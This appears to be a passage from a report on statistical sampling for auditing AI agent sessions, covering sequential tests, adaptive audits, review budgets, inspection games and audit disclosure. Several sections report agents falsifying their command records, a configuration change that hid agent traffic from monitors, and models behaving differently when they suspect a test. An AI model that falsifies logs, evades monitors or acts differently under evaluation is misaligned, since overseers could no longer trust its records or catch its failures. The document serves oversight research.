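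Close races need far larger samples. With two candidates and a 10% risk limit, this method needs about 330 valid votes on average at a margin of 12 percentage points, and about 740,000 at a quarter of a point. Georgia's first risk-limiting audit, of the 2020 presidential race, amounted to a hand count of every vote (Scanlan, 2020, *Statewide audit results reaffirm Biden winner in Georgia*). An AI service whose failure rate is very close to the tolerable rate would also need a far larger sample.

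### What AI auditors can borrow from elections

The most useful idea is to keep counting when the evidence is inconclusive, as election officials do. A company that has used up its 600 reviews will be tempted to keep running the system as before, but it could commit in advance to a full review if the sample doesn't confirm that the system is acceptable. This is feasible for a group such as the 500 sessions in which agents can change the company's own servers. Stratum A is too large to review in full, so the company would have to commit to restricting the agents' permissions there instead.

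Full review is also a weaker fallback in AI audits than in election audits. A complete hand count determines the winner by definition, but reviewers who read every session may still miss failures.

The paper record is harder to replace in an AI audit. *RiLACS* (2021) develops statistical methods for risk-limiting audits, and its guarantee holds only if the paper trail is trustworthy. IFES's *Risk-Limiting Audits* (2021), a guide from an organisation that supports elections worldwide, lists verifiable paper records and a trustworthy audit trail among the prerequisites. Voters can check a paper ballot before they cast it, and the ballot exists independently of the machine that counts it. An AI company's log usually comes from the company's own software and includes explanations written by the agent under review. The log may also be incomplete, and reviewing it in steps doesn't recover the missing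 records.

Auditors could still use public dice rolls to select sessions. If an outside evaluator rolled the dice after the company had frozen a copy of its log, the company couldn't choose which sessions the evaluator would read or alter them beforehand.

### Evidence that stays valid at any time

Wald's guarantee depends on two rates chosen in advance. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) notes that the guarantee was not designed for hypotheses that change with the data. *Anytime-valid* methods allow such hypotheses and let the team stop or continue for any reason, including a hunch or a lack of budget.

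The usual explanation involves betting. Suppose the team starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against the claim that at least 1% of sessions fail. Each clean session multiplies its money by 0.999 / 0.99, or about 1.009, and each failure multiplies it by 0.1. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

0.99 × (0.999 / 0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1

At any higher rate the average is below 1. So if the claim is true, the team can't expect to make money, no matter when it stops. Ville's inequality, a theorem, then implies that the chance of its money ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore reject the claim if its money reaches $20, with the usual 5% risk of rejecting a true claim. Statisticians call this kind of running total an *e-process*.

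The team can check the results after every session and extend the sample as often as it likes, but this requires somewhat larger samples. It needs 332 sessions if it finds no failures, compared with 299 for a sample of fixed size, and 587 if it finds one, compared with 473.

### Letting past results guide the next selection

Zhou and colleagues use this kind of betting to solve the harder problem of what a team can conclude, with a statistical guarantee, from a guided search for failures. AI developers often test a system on just 10 to 50 cases and choose each new case based on what has already gone wrong. The risk of drawing a wrong conclusion from such a search is normally unknown.

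It can't estimate the average failure rate, but it can test the claim that the system serves every sizeable group of cases well enough. In the main experiments, a sizeable group is one that contains at least 5% of all cases, and the system serves it well enough if its answers are correct at least 83% or 85% of the time. The audit proceeds as follows:

1. Use the results so far to choose a group that might be doing badly.
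2. Draw a case at random from that group.
3. Have a person judge the system's answer.
4. Increase the money if the answer is wrong and reduce it if the answer is right.
5. Stop and report a poorly served group if the money passes $20. Otherwise, return to step 1.

Suppose the required accuracy is 85% and the auditor bets that the chosen group's accuracy is only 60%. Each correct answer multiplies the auditor's money by 0.60 / 0.85, or 0.71, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.40 / 0.15, or 2.67. Six wrong answers and eight correct ones would turn $1 into about $22, so the auditor could stop after 14 cases.

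The guarantee still holds because the auditor chooses each group before seeing the next result. If every group has an accuracy of at least 85%, every available bet has an average multiplier of 1 or less, and no way of choosing among such bets makes a profit on average. The auditor also has to count the losses, so a wrong guess reduces the money available for the next bet. Someone who bets on 20 customers separately and reports only the worst one has discarded 19 losing bets.

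Those losses leave the auditor with less to bet after a slow start, so Zhou and colleagues tested versions that adjust the assumed accuracy as results come in, and versions that divide the initial dollar among many possible starting times. Dividing the dollar keeps some money in reserve until the auditor has learned where to look. A version with both changes detected failing groups most often.

### When an adaptive audit ends in a pass

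Zhou and colleagues add a second bet so that an audit can also end in a pass. This bet tests the claim that the auditor's strategy will settle on failing groups within a set limit, such as 40 cases, and keep choosing them. The auditor can't usefully test this claim before reaching the limit, because a strategy that has found nothing in 39 cases might still succeed on the fortieth. After that, correct answers increase the money in the second bet, and the system passes if the total exceeds $20.

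The risk of a false conclusion from the two bets together is at most 5%, not 10%, because the two claims can't both be true. A strategy can't settle on failing groups in a system that has none.

A pass means only that the auditor was still choosing at least some acceptable groups when the budget ran out. Zhou and colleagues prove that if the auditor's strategy is certain to find a failing group eventually whenever one exists, a pass with a large enough budget shows that the system has no failing group of the specified size. Few auditors with a budget of 40 cases could claim to have such a strategy.

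### The experiments

The first experiment used 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Zhou and colleagues simulated a system that was at least 85% accurate in biology and physics but less accurate in chemistry, at 25–40% in the most severe version and 60–77% in the mildest. Their automated auditor had no access to the subject labels. After each result, it retrained small neural networks to predict which questions the system would get wrong. If the 5% of questions with the lowest predicted accuracy were below the threshold, it drew from those. Otherwise, it explored more widely. Each audit could use up to 250 judgments, and the researchers ran every version 100 times.

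The adaptive auditor detected the weakness in chemistry much more often than auditors with sampling plans fixed in advance. An auditor who already knew where the weakness was could finish in as few as 15 to 25 cases. When the system had no failing group, none of the methods falsely reported one.

The fixed plans also often passed systems that did have a failing group. These plans had failed to focus on the weakness, so the passes were not statistical errors, but they show that a pass from a weak auditor is little evidence that a system is sound. Better auditors needed many more cases to pass a sound system because they were better at finding its weakest areas.

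The second experiment used a real system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. People had already judged its output for 81 notes in 28 categories, or 2,268 items. The system agreed with them on 88% of the items, above the required 83%, but 11 categories fell below 83%. The worst, at 58%, was identifying high-priority patients, such as possible victims of abuse. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories and again outperformed the fixed plans. Each category makes up only 3.6% of the items, so a failing group with at least 5% of the items must include items from more than one category.

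### How much the guarantee covers

When the first bet succeeds, the team can say with a known error risk that a poorly served group exists. It doesn't learn the group's exact boundaries, the group's failure rate or the failure rate of the whole service. The team also has to draw cases at random from groups of the required size. If an engineer picks the worst case each time, or a language model invents the cases, the audit may succeed by exposing a weakness that affects far fewer than 5% of real users. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this problem for invented cases.

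Reviewers' judgments also have to be accurate, particularly when the tolerable rate is low. If reviewers wrongly mark one clean session in 200 as a failure, a group with no failures will appear to have a failure rate of 0.5%, five times the example company's limit.

Failing to find a poorly served group is much weaker evidence than finding one. The auditor may have looked in the wrong places, the group may be smaller than the minimum size, or the budget may have been too small. Zhou and colleagues tested the method only with automated auditors, so how well it would work with human auditors is unknown.

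The small samples also depend on failures being common. In both experiments, the worst groups failed at least a quarter of the time, whereas stratum A fails 1% of the time. Stratum A also contains only 2% of the sessions, so the example company would first have to lower the minimum group size from 5% to 2%. If it then bet on stratum A from the start, against a tolerable rate of 0.1%, it would need about 270 sessions on average to reach $20. An auditor who had to discover stratum A would do far worse, because the first 40 random sessions from the whole service have a 98% chance of containing no failures, and the auditor would then have nothing to learn from. The company would do better to start from failures it already knows about or from its engineers' suspicions. The method's guarantee would still hold, because it doesn't depend on where the idea for the next group comes from.

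## Choosing which transcripts, actions and deployments to review

The example company's team wants to use its 600 monthly reviews to catch the worst failures quickly, limit how many failures it could be missing, and check that its reviewers notice failures in what they read. No single way of picking sessions does all of this, so the team has to divide its reviews among several methods and keep the results separate.

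### A selection procedure

1. Write down the claim, with a population, a period and a rate. "Fewer than 5% of stratum A's unflagged sessions in November were failures" is a claim that a sample can support. "The agents are safe" is not.
2. List the population, and check the list against another system's records. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic. But it did not run its reasoning monitors on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point out.
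3. Set aside what someone must always review, such as sessions in which an agent gave itself new permissions. This group has to be small. Reading all 500 sessions in which agents can change the company's own servers would use up five sixths of the month's reviews.
4. Draw the rest at random, within strata if the groups differ, and save the program's settings so that someone else can repeat the draw.
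5. Decide in advance how to respond to each possible result.
6. Report each part of the sample separately, including any part in which reviewers found nothing.

### A month's 600 reviews

Suppose that the company's screen catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of clean sessions in every stratum. The team could divide its reviews like this:

| Part | Reviews | How the team picks them | What they support |
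|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged sessions | 150 | Most severe possible harm first | A list of failures to fix, but no rate |
| Unflagged sessions | 300 | At random, 100 per stratum | An upper limit for each stratum's unflagged sessions |
| Seeded cases | 50 | Known failures hidden among the unflagged sessions | An estimate of how many failures reviewers notice |
| Follow-up | 100 | Held back until the team has found something | How far a known failure extends |

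For simplicity, suppose the 150 most severe flags all come from stratum A, the agents with powerful permissions. The screen flags 358 sessions there, of which 160 are failures, so the 150 would contain about 67 failures. A random 150 from all 10,363 flags would contain about five. But nobody would read the flags from stratum B, where 7% are real failures, and the team couldn't use the 67 to estimate a failure rate for the service.

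Only the random part gives a bound. If all 100 sessions from a stratum are clean, up to 2.95% of its unflagged sessions could still be failures:

| Stratum | Unflagged sessions | Actual failures among them | Most failures compatible with 100 clean reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19,642 | 40 | About 580 |
| B | 178,058 | 36 | About 5,250 |
| C | 791,937 | 16 | About 23,400 |

There is about an 80% chance that all 300 will be clean. Each limit has 95% confidence on its own. To be 95% confident of all three at once, the team should use 4% instead of 3%. Both figures are far above the company's tolerable rate of 0.1%. Even after a year of clean samples from an unchanged service, the limit for A's unflagged sessions would be 0.25%.

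Drawing all 300 from the unflagged sessions as a whole would lower the overall limit from 2.4% to 1%, but only about six of them would come from stratum A. The equal split makes sense if the company cares most about its powerful agents.

To limit the failures in the whole of stratum A, the team also has to count its 208 unread flags as possible failures. If reviewers recognise every failure they read, that gives

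67 + 208 + 580 = 855

or 4.3% of the stratum. Reading more of A's flags would lower this number.

The team hides the seeded cases among unflagged sessions because reviewers already expect failures among the flagged ones. If reviewers notice 40 of the 50, they probably notice between 66% and 90% of failures like these. At 66%, the upper limit after 100 clean reviews rises from 3% to about 4.5%. The share they normally notice could be even lower, because seeing a failure in every seventh session may make them unusually alert. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that it has not extensively evaluated the human-review stage of its monitoring. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists similar checks on the company's monitors, including recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current internal traffic.

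The 100 reserved reviews let the team follow up on what it finds. Suppose one failure involved a payment tool that agents also used in 400 other sessions. If the team reads 100 of those at random and finds no failures, it can be 95% confident that at most ten of the 400 are failures. The team shouldn't add these reviews to the random 300, because it picked them for using the same tool as a known failure.

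If the company restricted agents' permissions after any failure in A's random sample, it would do so in about 18% of months even if nothing had changed. It could instead restrict permissions immediately when a failure is severe, and start with the follow-up reviews when it is minor.

### Transcripts that are private or long

Some customers don't let staff read their sessions, and others agree only if the company removes personal details. The team should draw its sample first and remove the details afterwards. If it first discards the sessions whose details are hard to remove, those sessions have no chance of selection. If 5% of the service's sessions, or 50,000, are closed to reviewers, finding no problems in a sample of the others provides no evidence about them, though the company may still be able to run its screen on the closed sessions.

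Using outside auditors creates another privacy risk, because copies of transcripts could leave the company. Charnock and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the developer's premises and devices, and that the developer check any material before it leaves, as some research centres do with health data. The auditor should still draw the random sample, since a company that chose the transcripts could leave out embarrassing ones.

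Reviewers are tempted to replace long transcripts with shorter ones, which would bias the sample if long sessions fail more often. A reviewer who can't read all 500 steps of a run could draw 50 at random. Each step then has a 10% chance of selection, so each failing step in the sample counts as ten in the estimate. The reviewer can read the surrounding steps for context, but should not count any failures in them.

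Reviewing long agent runs can be expensive. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. Charnock and colleagues report that the work grew from two days to six at OpenAI's offices and used about $400,000 of AI computing.

The investigators also found that transcripts can be unreliable. They estimated that about 10% of agent activity was missing, and agents had used techniques for falsifying the record of their commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts reviewed. A team can guard against this by comparing the commands in a few sampled transcripts with the records of the machines that ran them.

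### Actions that cannot be undone

Reviewing a sample of actions afterwards is a poor safeguard against an agent that deletes a database or pays the wrong person. If reviewers read 1% of payments, they will see about one in every 100 wrong payments, and only after the money has gone. OpenAI's monitor reads each coding session within 30 minutes of its end, which would also be too late to stop a payment. Taylor and colleagues explain that a core approach to overseeing agents is to use monitors that block harmful actions before they cause damage.

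Google describes a system of this kind, according to Charnock and colleagues. A program checks each proposed action against a set of rules, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user to confirm. The example company could sort its agents' actions in the same way and use sampling to test whether the rules work:

| Action | Before it happens | What the auditor samples later |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo, such as editing a draft | Allow it | Actions that went ahead without a check |
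| Hard to undo, such as paying an invoice | Ask a person | Payments in the bank's records, to see whether each has an approval |
| Never acceptable, such as deleting a database that has no backup | Block it | Blocked attempts, and test requests that the program should block |

If agents asked a person to approve 3,000 payments a month and each took a minute to check, the checks would take 50 hours, half the time the team spends on its 600 reviews. People who approve thousands of correct payments may also stop checking carefully.

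Making the action reversible is often better. If the company keeps deleted files for 30 days and holds outgoing emails for ten minutes, people can correct the mistakes that a screen finds in that time. An auditor can then rely more on a later sample, but should check that the backups work, for example by restoring a few deleted files chosen at random.

### Customers and sites as sampling units

Some faults are in a deployment's set-up, and reviewers may not see them in any transcript. When METR tested Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026, it found that changing one setting made an agent's traffic look as if it came from another program, so the monitors ignored it. To find out how common such faults are, an auditor has to sample customers or sites and examine each one's permissions, logging and safeguards.

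The most developed rules for this are in IAF's *Audit and Certification of a Management System Operated by a Multi-Site Organization* (2023). IAF, the International Accreditation Forum, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies' management systems. It lets them visit only some of a company's sites if the sites do very similar work, as bank branches do. For a company with x sites, the minimum number of visits, rounded up, is:

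| Audit | Sites to visit | Out of 1,700 sites |
|---|---|---|
| First audit | √x | 42 |
| Yearly check | 0.6 × √x | 25 |
| Renewal, if the system has worked well | 0.8 × √x | 33 |

The certifier picks at least a quarter of these sites at random. It chooses the rest to be as different from one another as possible, considering factors such as complaints, earlier audit results and site size. It has to visit more sites if the work is especially risky or complex.

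The square-root rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't correspond to any fixed level of confidence, and it gives a much weaker check on companies with fewer sites. Suppose that 10% of a company's sites are badly run and the certifier picks every site at random. With 100 sites, it visits ten and has a 33% chance of missing all the bad ones. With 1,700 sites, it visits 42, and the chance falls to about 1%.

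The random part of the sample is also small, because IAF requires the certifier to draw only 11 of the 42 sites at random. If those 11 have no problems, the upper confidence limit on the share of bad sites among the 1,700 is 24%, or about 400 sites. If all 42 were drawn at random and had no problems, the limit would be 6.8%. The 31 sites not drawn at random may be more likely to reveal a problem, but their results don't lower the 24% limit.

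IAF's response to failures is stricter. If one site has a major fault, the whole company can't be certified until it corrects the fault, and it can't avoid this by dropping the site from the audit. The company also has to investigate whether other sites have the same problem. The certifier then takes larger or more frequent samples until it is satisfied.

These rules would suit a bank that runs the same agent in 1,700 branches better than an AI developer with 1,700 customers. IAF requires a head office that can order corrections at every site, and it excludes independent organisations grouped under one system. A developer can change its model for every customer but may have little control over how customers set up their agents.

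Where sites differ too much to sample, IAF requires auditors to visit all of them at first and 30% in each yearly check. Applied to customers, the yearly rule would mean examining 510 of them, which few auditors could manage. An auditor could instead examine every customer whose agents can do serious damage and a random sample of 59 others. If none of the 59 had serious faults, the auditor could conclude with 95% confidence that no more than 5% of the customers in that group do.

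### Why inspections should be unpredictable

Random selection also makes it harder for people to prepare for a check or to break rules when nobody is looking. A simple *inspection game*, a model from game theory, shows how often an inspector needs to look. Suppose that someone gains g by breaking a rule and loses L if caught. If the chance of being caught is q, breaking the rule brings an average gain of

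(1 − q) × g − q × L

The expected gain from breaking a rule is negative when the chance of being caught, q, is greater than g / (g + L), where g is the gain if the violation goes undetected and L is the loss if it is caught. For example, suppose an engineer saves $200 worth of time by switching off logging and would lose $5,000 in pay if caught. Breaking the rule stops being worthwhile when the chance of being caught exceeds 200 / 5,200, or 3.8%. If inspectors notice only 60% of the violations in front of them, they have to inspect 6.4% of the time to reach that threshold.

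A uniform sample of 600 sessions gives each session a 0.06% chance of review. At that rate, the loss from being caught would have to be about 1,670 times the gain to deter someone. The company would do better to check a random 7% of engineers' set-ups each month, which takes much less work than reading 7% of their sessions.

A fixed schedule weakens deterrence. If inspections always take place on the first Monday of the month, the chance of being caught is zero on every other day. Deterrence can also weaken when inspections succeed, because they look like a waste of money once everyone follows the rule and there are no violations to find. If the company then stops inspecting, the incentive to break the rule returns. The company should commit to an inspection rate and keep to it through long periods without findings.

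The game fits employees, contractors and firms fairly well, because they usually know what they stand to lose. Charnock and colleagues note that inspectors of nuclear material, drug factories and restaurants all make unannounced visits. They think surprise visits to AI developers would show evaluators normal working conditions and encourage good practice all year. But such visits are costly, because evaluators need vetting and secure devices, and staff have to be available at short notice. Charnock and colleagues would prefer evaluators to be present continuously. IAF, by contrast, has certifiers tell the head office in advance which sites they will visit, so that it can prepare.

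Whether the game fits an AI model is much less clear. A model has no salary to lose, and a session can't be penalized after it ends. The developer might retrain the model after finding a failure, but nobody knows whether that prospect generally affects a model's behavior as the prospect of a fine affects an engineer's. Training a model against failures that reviewers catch could also teach it to hide them better. Even if random selection doesn't deter failures, it is still useful for measuring how often they occur.

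### Models that suspect a test

Testing a model before release cannot replace sampling real use, because the model may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) report in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that models often say they recognise an evaluation and occasionally change their behaviour as a result.

Models can behave worse in safety tests than in real use, the reverse of the usual worry that a model will behave better when it suspects a test. Hsu and Arnesen compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, where agents met warnings, restrictions or obstacles, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose, or a false one, changed the results substantially in opposite directions. The gap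 between tests and real situations was largest for models that most often stated a wrong guess about the purpose.

A failure rate from tests may therefore be too high or too low. A sample of real sessions avoids this problem if the auditor draws it after the sessions have ended, because the draw leaves no clue for the model to notice. But overseeing models in real use is getting harder too. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports evidence from its pre-release tests that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

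### How comprehension audits choose what to examine

Bodkin and colleagues propose questioning researchers about AI-written work, and they also combine judgmental and random sampling. Auditors have a set number of audits and wide discretion over what to audit. They can pick work because it is important or new, because nobody has audited that team, or because there are signs that people have stopped reviewing it. They should also pick a portion at random, either overall or within each team, so that they can follow trends.

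Bodkin and colleagues don't specify how large that portion should be, which is a weakness. Their budget of 17 audits a quarter is enough to reliably detect a 25% failure rate only if all 17 are chosen at random. If the auditors chose only five at random, which is IAF's minimum, those five would have a 76% chance of including a failure, compared with 99% for 17. The other 12 might well raise the overall chance, but nobody could calculate by how much.

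Other parts of the proposal are stricter than IAF's rules. Researchers don't know that auditors are preparing to question them, and they get too little notice to study the work before the meeting. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the company must pause the work. When auditors drop a candidate they picked by judgment, they must write down why, and a review board tracks how often this happens.

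Bodkin and colleagues also want separate results for audits meant to cover the whole organisation and audits prompted by signs of risk. The example company could easily copy this. No company has tried the full scheme, so its choices, such as how much notice to give, rest on argument alone.

### What laws and standards require

Neither the EU AI Act nor the main voluntary standards appear to prescribe a method for sampling transcripts. Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do. Bodkin and colleagues note that the required level of understanding is not well specified.

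ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, covers whether a company has suitable processes. Anthropic and OpenAI are both certified to it. IAF's rules apply to certifiers of management systems in general, so they presumably cover these certificates when a company has several sites, unless a more specific scheme takes precedence. The rules would then determine how many offices the certifier visits, but not how many transcripts anyone reads.

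AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets conditions for evaluators' independence, access and openness. SecureBio, which helped develop the standard, describes how it complies, for example by disclosing which model versions it could use and saying publicly if its access was inadequate. None of its examples concerns the choice of transcripts. An auditor could probably meet all of these conditions after reading 50 hand-picked sessions, so readers also need to know how the auditor chose them.

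### What an audit report should disclose

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canadian government guidance from ISED, requires evaluators to describe the context of their measurements well enough for readers to judge how widely the results apply. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a template with six kinds of information: who the auditors were, the scope, the methods, the resources they could use, the integrity of the process, and how others can review it. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators should state whether any redactions affect the conclusions.

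The report on a sample-based audit should include at least the following items. The entries show how the example company might fill them in after a month in which all 300 randomly sampled sessions appeared clean.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 5% of stratum A's unflagged sessions in November were failures |
| Population and list | 1,000,000 logged sessions, not including staff runs without logging |
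| Unit | One session, read in full |
| Definition of failure | The written rules and examples that reviewers used |
| Selection | 150 flagged sessions by severity, 300 unflagged at random, 50 seeded cases, 100 for follow-up |
| Chance of selection in the random part | 1 in 196 in A, 1 in 1,781 in B, 1 in 7,919 in C |
| Sessions drawn but not read | None |
| Failures found | 54 among the flagged sessions and none among the random ones, with follow-up results listed separately |
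| Reviewer accuracy | Reviewers noticed 40 of the 50 seeded cases |
| Upper limit for A's unflagged sessions | 2.95% at 95% confidence, or about 4.5% if reviewers notice only 66% of failures |
| Response | What the company had planned to do, what it did, and any change to the plan |
| Auditors | Who they were, who paid them, what they could see, and whether redactions affect the conclusions |
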